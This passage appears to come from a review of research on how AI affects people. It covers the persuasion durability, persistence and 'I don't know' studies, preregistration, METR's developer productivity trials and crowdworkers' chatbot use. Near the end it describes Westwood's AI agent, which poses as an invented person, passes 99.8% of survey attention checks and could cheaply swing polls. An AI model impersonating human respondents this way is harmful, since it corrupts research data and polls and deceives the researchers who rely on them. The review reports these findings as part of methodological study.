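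Time is a further problem, because a campaign needs the effect to last until people vote. In the first of the 19-model experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Talking also lost its advantage over reading. At first, conversation moved people by 8.8 points and a single 200-word message by 6.1, but a month later the figures were 3.2 and 3.0. A campaign that started early might do about as well with a leaflet. (Argyle's team found no clear advantage for conversation even at first, perhaps because their conversations were shorter.)

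The expert study followed people for longer, contacting participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead was down to 1.5 points. This follow-up was not preregistered, and demand effects may have inflated the early figures.

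The donation experiment measured behavior, which persuasion may not change even when it changes what people say. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The money was real, but the sums were very small and the researchers had just given participants the bonus. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

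An experiment inside a real campaign would avoid many of these problems. The campaign would randomly choose which voters to invite to a chat, and researchers would later survey both groups without mentioning the chat. The analysis would have to include everyone invited, even those who ignored the message. Detecting an average effect as small as 0.2 points would require hundreds of thousands of survey answers. The campaign would also have to use the same version of the model throughout.

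## Loss of persistence and judgment after AI help, and what preregistration adds

Two papers from 2026 measured how people think for themselves when they have an AI's help or have just lost it. One found that people solved fewer problems and gave up more often after losing the AI. The other found that people with an AI almost never said "I don't know". Both teams repeated their own experiments. The first effect shrank by about half when the team improved the design. The second appeared in every repeat, but the team had chosen questions that the AI got wrong, which makes the result easy to misread.

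### Fraction problems after the AI disappears

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues asked 354 Americans on Prolific to solve 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, 191 randomly chosen participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The AI was then removed without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on right answers, so the team treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

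People who had lost access to the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%. The control group, which had worked alone throughout, solved 73% and skipped 11%. The effect size for solving was −0.42.

These figures leave out anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. The second rule was meant to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. Together, the rules removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group (25%) and 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The control group therefore lost its weakest members while the AI group kept most of its weakest members, which would produce a gap even if the AI had no effect.

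By a rough calculation, this could account for some or all of the gap. Removing a quarter of the AI group as well would have taken out another 42 people. If those 42 solved none of the last three problems, the other 143 averaged 74%, and the gap disappears. If they solved a fifth, the others averaged 68%, which leaves a gap of 5 points. The difference in skipping would disappear if the 42 skipped about half of the problems.

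Liu and colleagues recognised this flaw and ran a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the team excluded people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. In the first experiment, only the AI group lost a sidebar, and the sudden change might have distracted or annoyed people. In the second, the control group also had a sidebar, which vanished at the same point. It showed worked solutions to the three easy problems, which everyone had already seen, so it gave the control group no extra information.

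This time the AI group solved 71% of the last three problems and the control group 77%, an effect size of −0.19. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, but this difference was not significant.

### Why the gap shrank, and what is left of it

The new exclusion rule is probably the main reason for the drop, since the 6-point gap is close to the 5 points calculated above. But the team changed the sidebar at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two fixes. The three easy problems also gave the AI group some unaided practice, which may have narrowed the gap. Chance is possible too, since a drop this large would occur between two runs of the same experiment about one time in nine.

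The remaining gap may exist because the AI group learned less, rather than because the AI did any damage. People get better at fractions with practice, and the control group had worked through 11 problems while many AI users copied answers. One of the three final problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one. To tell lost practice from lost ability, the experiment would need a third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated. The team also gave the two groups different instructions, encouraging only the control group to use pen and paper and take their time.

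At the end, 61% of the AI group reported that they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who reported asking for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who reported not using the AI solved 89%. People chose how to use the AI, so these differences don't show that copying does the harm. Those who didn't use it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, because they did better than the control group (77%) even though neither group had any help. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems, but such a short test can miss real differences in ability.

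### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with significance set at the 5% level. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of studies to find a significant result. Because *d* is squared, a study needs four times as many people to detect an effect half the size. Detecting an effect of 0.42 takes 89 people per group, and detecting one of 0.19 takes 435. Liu's second experiment had about 290 per group, so it had roughly a 63% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in skipping (0.10), it would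 have needed about 1,570 per group.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. The table assumes that the true effect is 0.19, ignoring its sign, and that many teams test it with groups of the same size:

| People per group | Chance of a significant result | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 89 | 24% | 0.29 | 0.38 |
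| 435 | 80% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

With 50 people per group, only teams that overestimate the effect by chance get a significant result. If journals publish only those results, readers will think the effect is about 0.5. The large studies have much less of this problem because most of their estimates are significant, including many that are slightly too low.

Liu's third experiment used reading questions in the style of the SAT, the American college admissions test. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Among the 168 people analysed, the AI group got 76% of the last three right and the control group 89%, an effect size of −0.42. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

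The experiment is a conceptual replication in which lost practice is a weaker explanation than it was for fractions, because five questions are unlikely to make anyone a much better reader. But with about 84 people per group, only an estimated effect larger than 0.30 in magnitude could have been significant, so the estimate of −0.42 may well overstate the true effect. Its margin of error, from −0.73 to −0.11, includes the −0.19 found in the second experiment. The skipping result rests on about 20 skipped questions in the AI group and two or three in the control group.

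There is fairly good evidence that people do a little worse just after losing access to an AI. The evidence that they give up more easily is weaker, because this effect was clear only in the flawed first experiment and the small third one. The team tested people immediately afterward, so it is not known whether either effect lasts even an hour.

### "I don't know" when the AI is wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

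The table gives the share of questions that people declined, counting blanks and random typing as declined. In Studies 2 to 4, the team paid half the participants for accuracy, and the table includes only the other half.

| Study | People | AI advice | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | Recorded, on request | 44% | 3% |
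| 2 | 812 | Recorded, on request | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 843 | Recorded, on request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 853 | Recorded, always shown | 35% | 1% |

Study 1b directly replicated Study 1a, except that it showed participants some of the AI's saved wrong answers instead of live ones, because the live AI had failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The effect appeared again in Study 1b and in every later study. Its size varied mainly because the people without AI declined to answer at different rates across studies, even though they came from the same platform and answered the same questions. They declined least often in Study 2, which also asked how confident they were in each answer. The team suspects that asking this encouraged guessing.

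Because the AI's answers were wrong, knowledge can be ruled out as the reason people with access to it said "I don't know" less often. They hardly ever learned the right answer, so the drop must come from having an answer available. Confidence also rose, from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale among people who were not paid for accuracy.

Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that the fall can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was bad. This goes too far, because whether delegating was sensible depends on what people could have known. The published procedure mentions no warning that the AI would be wrong. In the paid groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing. Someone who expected the AI to be right 80% of the time would expect to gain 6 cents per question by copying it. But people who were paid for accuracy asked for advice less often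 and got more answers right, so some of the copying was probably careless.

The study also can't show how AI affects accuracy in general, because the team picked questions the AI would get wrong. Without payment, people with AI got 9% of the questions right and people without it got 27.5%. With questions the AI could answer, accuracy would presumably have risen. Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were often right on five of the six questions when the team tried them. The answer key may have widened the gap further. On the question about which vehicle a character drives, the vague guess "a car" counts as correct, but the AI's specific answer, a Fiat 500, does not.

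News coverage mostly left out this distinction. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* applied the result to AI advice in general. It also reported that "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, the largest of the five falls. In the OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an automated monitor that logs AI incidents classed the experiment as a direct harm.

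Nobody has yet tested whether AI help makes people say "I don't know" less often to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If it does, that may not be bad. An outside team could repeat the original experiment fairly closely without a working model, because the AI's wrong answers were saved. A team that used a current chatbot instead would probably find that AI makes people more accurate, and both results could be correct.

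### What a preregistration fixes in advance

In a preregistration, researchers publicly state their hypotheses, number of participants, main outcome, rules for excluding people and statistical test before they collect any data. They can still depart from the plan, but readers can see that they did.

Without a preregistered plan, a team can keep recruiting until the result is significant, drop participants whose data weaken the result, report only the outcomes that were significant, or present an unexpected finding as a prediction. People can do all of this in good faith, because each choice looks reasonable at the time. If an AI has no effect and a team tests five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

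Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered every study except 1b, which they considered too similar to 1a to need it. They predicted that payment would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three studies that tested the second prediction supported it. Without the public preregistrations, they could have left that prediction out and led with the finding that payment improved accuracy, which they labelled exploratory.

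The plans also specified how to test the prediction. In Study 3, payment raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. These increases are similar in percentage points (9 and 6), but the share rose by only about a quarter without AI and quadrupled with it. The preregistered analysis compared percentage points. Without preregistration, the team could have chosen either measure after seeing the data.

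Liu and colleagues don't mention preregistering their experiments. A preregistration would have shown readers that the exclusion rule in the first experiment was set before the data were collected, but it would not have improved the rule. A registered report might have, because reviewers criticise the plan before data collection and could have noticed that people with an AI would pass the test by copying. The journal also agrees in advance to publish the study whatever the results, which stops the kind of selection that inflates estimates from small studies. But as of January 2023, none of the more than 300 journals that offered registered reports was in human-computer interaction, according to Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues in *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*.

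### The extra choices that AI brings

Studies with AI give researchers more choices to make. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the model and its version, the exact prompt, settings such as randomness, and what to do when the model refuses or gives a garbled reply. To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse, so a researcher who reported only one combination could have supported almost any conclusion.

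In that test the AI was the participant, so each extra run cost almost nothing. Rerunning an experiment on people until it works is harder, because every participant costs money. But a team can still try many prompts on a chatbot, and on a few pilot participants, before the main study. Suppose it tests 15 persuasive prompts on 20 people each and preregisters the one that worked best. The main study is a fair test of that prompt but a poor guide to how persuasive the chatbot usually is.

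Vaccaro's proposed preregistration form asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried first, the full wording of the prompt, and an exact version label instead of just "GPT-4". Teams that need to adjust as they go can register the rule in advance, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. A dishonest team could still lie about its pilots, as Vaccaro accepts, but it would leave a record that others could check.

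### How often researchers preregister and share data

Collins, whose doubts about this field came up earlier, also asked many researchers for their data and materials. About 20%, mostly in economics, management and business schools, replied within a day and sent them. Most of the others never replied, and no computer scientists sent anything.

Surveys of human-computer interaction research, most of them focused on CHI, the field's main conference, support parts of this one reader's impression, though they cover much more than AI. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues cite a review that found only 32 preregistered papers at CHI from 2018 to 2021. *Towards Sustainable Research Data Management in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) counts 1,368 CHI papers in 2018 and 2019 alone, so the rate was below 2.5%. However, many of those papers were not experiments and had no hypothesis to register. Chakravorti,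 Gautam and Rajtmajer (2025) interviewed 18 early-career researchers in the United States for *Embracing Transparency*, and only two had ever preregistered a study. The barriers to open practices included limited training, lack of time and no clear reward.

Estimates of data sharing are higher when authors report it than when researchers check the papers. In *Transparency of CHI Research Artifacts*, Wacharamanotham, Eisenring and colleagues surveyed CHI authors, and around 40% reported sharing some data. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues checked the papers directly, and found raw data for 7% of their 2022 sample and processed data for 17%. Part of the gap may arise because authors who share data were more likely to answer the survey. The 7% is close to Collins's estimate of fewer than one paper in ten. But Collins saw no improvement over time, whereas Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found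 that the 2022 papers did better than those from 2017 on 10 of 17 measures of transparency.

Even when a paper's data and analysis code are shared, its results can't always be reproduced. *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce every CHI paper that had shared both, which fully succeeded for 49% of them. This tested whether the shared data and code produce the published results, not whether a new study would replicate them.

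### Does preregistration make results more replicable?

A 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues seemed to show that preregistration makes findings more likely to replicate. Several laboratories ran four replications of each of 16 new findings from studies that had used preregistration, large samples and open methods. They reported that 86% of the replications were significant in the expected direction, with effects averaging 97% of the original size. By comparison, the replication project by Tyner and colleagues succeeded for about half of its papers.

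Spiegeloog's *Shall we do it Again?* (2024), an article by two psychology students in Amsterdam, describes the objections of Bak-Coleman and Devezer, who argued that the 86% replication rate was too generous. It counted any significant replication as a success, even when the effect was much smaller than the original. When the critics counted only replications that fell within the original's margin of error, the rate was 71%. They also pointed out that the authors had not preregistered the paper's central claim, that rigorous methods improve replicability. The journal later retracted the paper.

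Even without that problem, the design could not have supported the claim, because all 16 findings came from studies that used the rigorous methods and there was no comparison group. The studies also used these methods together, and large samples alone might explain most of the success, since they prevent much of the exaggeration shown in the table above.

Better evidence would come from randomly assigning research teams to preregister or not, then replicating all their findings. Vaccaro instead cites several comparisons in which preregistered studies reported smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This would be expected if preregistration reduces exaggeration, but researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

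The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom Spiegeloog also quotes, thinks preregistration is fine but less important than other improvements, such as describing methods more clearly and measuring better, including measuring participants' characteristics at the outset. In Liu's experiments, for example, the three easy problems at the start served as a baseline measurement and revealed a bias that preregistration could have left in place.

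## The developer productivity trial that could not be repeated

Liu's and Marcoccia's teams could repeat their experiments because people were willing to do fractions or a film quiz without AI for a few minutes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, needed programmers to give up AI for half of their tasks on real projects. In early 2025 it found enough willing programmers, and AI made them slower. When METR ran the trial again later that year, more programmers refused to work without AI, and some who took part withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without it. This time AI seemed to save time, but METR concluded that the data were too unreliable to show how much.

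### The first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. Every developer did both kinds of task, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result. Developers defined their tasks before this assignment, so they could not look more productive with AI by splitting their work into more pieces. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most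 used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks that allowed AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The simple averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own estimates, and the researchers adjusted for this to get 19%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

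Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. Developers overestimated AI, so they kept using it when it slowed them down. They knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex, and AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that developers relied on. AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warned that AI might well save time on smaller or newer projects, and that later models might save time even on the projects in the study.

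The evidence for a slowdown was not very strong, since the margin of error nearly included zero effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a re-analysis, also allows for the true effect to vary between studies. If effects vary as much as they do in medical trials, by its narrowest estimate a repeat with the same AI could find that tasks take anywhere from half as long to 2.4 times as long as they do without AI. One study isn't enough to estimate how much effects vary between studies, so this range depends heavily on the medical trials, which measured very different things. Still, the range is a reason not to assume that AI has improved whenever a repeat gives a different result.

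### The repeat

METR started the second trial in August 2025, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. It had 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives separate results for the returning developers and the new ones:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
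| Second trial, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both margins of error from the second trial include zero, so neither result shows on its own that AI saved time. The change since the first trial is harder to explain by chance. If the true effect had stayed the same, results as far apart as +19% and −18% would occur about one time in 40, and results as far apart as +19% and −4% about one time in 30. This rough calculation treats every task as independent.

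METR described the result for returning developers as "a speedup of -18%", which people have misread in opposite directions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says the repeat left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently because the reviewers read the 18% as another slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that treated the figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost, even though METR had called its data unreliable.

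### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR worried most about which developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI. One developer had already said after the first trial that they were unlikely to take part again for this reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline.

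Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and that AI would cut the time by 60% for 30 of them and by 5% for the other 70. If the developer withholds the 30, the researchers randomly assign only the 70 and correctly measure a saving of 5%. Across all 100 tasks, AI would save 30 × 0.6 = 18 hours plus 70 × 0.05 = 3.5 hours, or 21.5% of the total time. If the withheld tasks took ten hours each instead, the true saving would be about 50%, but the trial would still measure 5%.

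Random assignment can't correct for the tasks that developers withheld, because it only makes the groups of tasks within the trial comparable. Recruiting more developers who withhold the same kinds of task wouldn't help either. METR thinks the missing tasks and developers were a minority, but it can't correct the estimate because nobody timed those tasks.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the slowest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is, and AI looks less useful than it is.

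Self-reported task times had become less reliable. By late 2025 many developers used agents, which are AI tools that carry out a series of steps on their own, and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to tell METR how long each task had taken. In the first trial, self-reported times and screen recordings had given almost the same slowdown (24% and 25% on the same tasks).

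METR believes its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most. In the first trial, developers misjudged the average effect by about 40 percentage points, though they may still be able to tell which tasks AI helps with more. If they can't, the tasks they withheld would be much like the ones they submitted, and the bias would be small.

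### Why better models may not explain the reversal

The models improved between the trials, but several other things changed too. METR thinks developers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this partly on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

Developers used AI differently, because agents that work alone are a different tool from an assistant in a code editor. The ten returning developers also had months of extra practice with AI. They may have become slower without it, a possibility Becker and colleagues raised after the first trial. This would make AI appear to speed them up more, even if the AI had not improved.

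The ten are also only some of the original 16 developers. If those whom AI slowed most did not come back, the average would have changed even if nobody's speed had. METR has published the data from both trials, so other researchers may be able to recalculate the first result for those ten alone.

The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where AI should help more. They still saved less time than the returning developers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some developers said they now attempted different kinds of tasks, which suited agents. Others said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI, so the times with and without AI might not be for equivalent work.

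Some of these changes would make AI look better than in the first trial and others would make it look worse, and nobody can work out the net effect from the published results. The persuasion researchers avoided this problem by testing both versions of GPT-4o in one experiment. METR's trials took place months apart, and each compared working without AI to working with whatever AI the developers were using.

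### Six proposed replacements

METR listed six ways to continue the research. Each has a weakness:

| Proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | They cost more, and a few intense days may not resemble normal work |
| Records of how developers use AI | Developers choose when to use AI, and nobody sees how long the same work would have taken without it |
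| Questionnaires | People misjudge how much time AI saves them |
| Tasks set by the researchers | The result depends on which tasks the researchers pick |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | They don't measure how productive a person is with AI |
| Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing | Keen AI users are even less likely to join, and the estimate is less precise |

The last proposal would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, because they would know they had AI for all of them or none. But it compares different people, whose speeds vary a lot, so METR would need many more developers to get an equally precise estimate.

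Tasks set by researchers can make AI look too good. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, developers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI, but models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. Tests of AI working without a developer can also mislead. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of the code for tasks on several projects from the first trial, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, which developers on those projects still had to write.

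### Asking people, and reading their transcripts

METR tried the questionnaire with 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. *METR's Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends eight hours a day writing four documents and four pieces of code. AI then halves the time needed for code, so the engineer writes four documents and eight pieces of code. The original work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33%. The new work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 50%. If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in value is between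 these two figures. If AI made coding five times as fast, the figures in a similar example would be 67% and 200%, so a study would need to state which tasks it counted.

The survey's figures are open to doubt, partly because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between developers' beliefs and the measured results, reported the smallest gains. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. This isn't a direct contradiction, because the respondents were different people answering a different question.

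Records of AI use gave an even wider range. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using the agent Claude Code and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across the seven. METR treats these as rough upper limits, since staff use AI where they expect it to help and sometimes for work they would otherwise skip. The person with the largest saving usually ran more than two agents at once, so trials in which developers do one task at a time may miss part of the benefit.

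### Comparing firms, or comparing models

Economists can sometimes find a comparison group without asking anyone to give up AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. With agents, this was because colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back. The method assumes that early and late adopters would have followed the same trend without AI, which may be wrong if firms adopt AI when they are already growing. The method also becomes harder to use as fewer firms remain without AI.

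METR has since studied the pace of AI development inside Anthropic, again without an experiment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't reproduce the analysis.

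In the newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used AI. Participants in this pilot, published in November, had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

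Nobody has to work without AI in this design, and participants can't withhold tasks because everyone does the same one. The design also separates the effect of the model from the effects of time, pay and practice, which the two developer trials could not do. But it covers a single task with an easily measured goal and can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down on this task, as the older models did in the first trial, part of Fable 5's advantage would only offset that slowdown.

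## Crowdworkers who use AI, and automated survey respondents

A crowdworker assigned to a control group can use a chatbot without telling the researchers, whereas the developers who refused to work without AI told METR. Many of the experiments described so far recruited participants through online platforms, so their results depend on how often participants secretly use AI and whether all the participants are human. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI affects a small share of answers on Prolific and a large share on Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Even where the average share is small, the problem can be serious in particular studies, especially those that ask a control group not to use AI.

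### How the platforms work

On these platforms, a researcher posts a study with its length and pay, and members who meet the requirements choose whether to take it. The researcher then approves or rejects each person's work. Members aren't paid for rejected work, and each rejection lowers their approval rate, which many researchers use to screen people. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, for example, Xu and Malkin (2026) admitted only Americans with approval rates above 98% and paid them $1.25 for five minutes. According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the company checks members' identity documents and credits researchers with double the cost of any submission that its software attributes to an AI agent.

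Prolific members have taken part in far more studies than most people. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined the records of 408 members, who had started an average of about 1,750 studies each in just over three years. Someone with that much practice has probably seen the standard attention checks many times, and may be quick to guess what a persuasion experiment is about.

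Many members also know chatbots well. In a follow-up survey of 500 members, Sehgal and colleagues found that 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly and 32% at least daily. They did not survey the general public for comparison. Still, a platform like this is fairly good for studying regular users but poor for studying how newcomers react to a chatbot.

### Three separate problems

AI can get into a study's data in three ways. A real participant can use a chatbot to write some of the answers, or hand the whole survey to an AI agent, which reads the questions and fills in the form. An agent can also hold its own account on a platform, then find and complete studies with nobody involved. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that other researchers confuse these three cases.

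An agent with its own account is the hardest of these to set up, because it has to pass the identity checks and build a believable history over many studies. It could also do the most damage, since one operator could run many accounts. Evidence that people use chatbots to write answers does not show that such agents exist, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing about another.

### How many people use a chatbot

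*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a chatbot when asked to summarise medical abstracts. The team then repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They trained software to distinguish summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed from AI-generated ones, and it classified about a third of the new summaries as AI-generated. It flagged 55% of the summaries from people who had copied text during the task, but only 9% of the rest, which suggests that it was detecting real AI use.

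Newer rates vary enormously:

| Study | Platform and date | Task | Unit | Share with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, 2023 | Summarise an abstract | People | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summarise an abstract | Summaries | 33–35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Five-minute survey on drones and privacy | People | 8% |
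| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, July–August 2025 | The same survey | People | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Every kind of study | Submissions | 1% |

The last figure is the most informative because it doesn't rely on workers admitting to AI use or on guesses from the text of their answers. Sehgal and colleagues asked regular ChatGPT users for their chat histories and Prolific records, and matched the two by time. They then used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. ChatGPT had done so in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, and the rate did not rise over the three years.

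This is compatible with the much higher figures. Of the 408 people, 68% had used ChatGPT in a study at least once. Someone who used it in 5 studies out of 1,750 counts as a user, but only 0.3% of their submissions are affected. The heaviest 5% of users produced 64% of the assisted submissions. Veselovsky's team also chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, whereas most studies on Prolific probably give participants less reason to use one.

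The 1% could be too low, because 76% of the 408 also used other AI services, such as Gemini or Claude, whose records the researchers did not have. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, which would push the figure up. Even three times that average would be far below a third. A researcher who asks for an essay should still expect much more AI use than the average.

Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of Prolific members in which people who were newer to the platform, male, Black, Republican or college-educated more often said they had used AI to help with writing. Differences between such groups' answers in a study could therefore partly reflect differences in AI use.

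### Asking people not to use AI

Veselovsky's team tested ways to prevent chatbot use by randomly assigning 720 people to different versions of the summary task. With no restrictions, the estimated rate of AI use was 27.6%. Asking people directly not to use AI lowered it to 24.0%, disabling copy and paste lowered it to 24.1%, and both together lowered it to 15.8%. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" had no clear effect.

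These measures can have side effects, and they don't always prevent AI use. People who received the direct request wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords, even among summaries that appeared to be human-written. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on MTurk, at least 27% of participants may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to questions that needed a sentence. On Prolific, suspected AI users fell from 4 in 50 to none with a request alone, but chance could easily explain a difference that small.

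Participants also risk little by ignoring a ban on AI use. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 cases in which someone used ChatGPT despite clear instructions not to and the researcher then decided whether to pay, and all 60 participants received payment.

### An agent that passes the tests

Concern about AI agents grew after *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested one that answered surveys as an invented person. Researchers have long relied on attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials of these checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also nearly always declined requests for things that AI can do but few people can, such as reciting the Constitution.

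Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 automated respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents each. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that each fake response costs about five cents, while a person typically earns $1.50 for the same survey.

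This is strong evidence that passing an attention check no longer shows that a respondent is human, but not that agents are already common, because Westwood's agent took Westwood's own surveys and did not have to get onto a platform first. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a co-founder of the sample provider CloudResearch, compares the difference to taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault. Litman has a commercial interest in platforms being seen as secure, but the distinction is sound.

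### The dispute over real contamination

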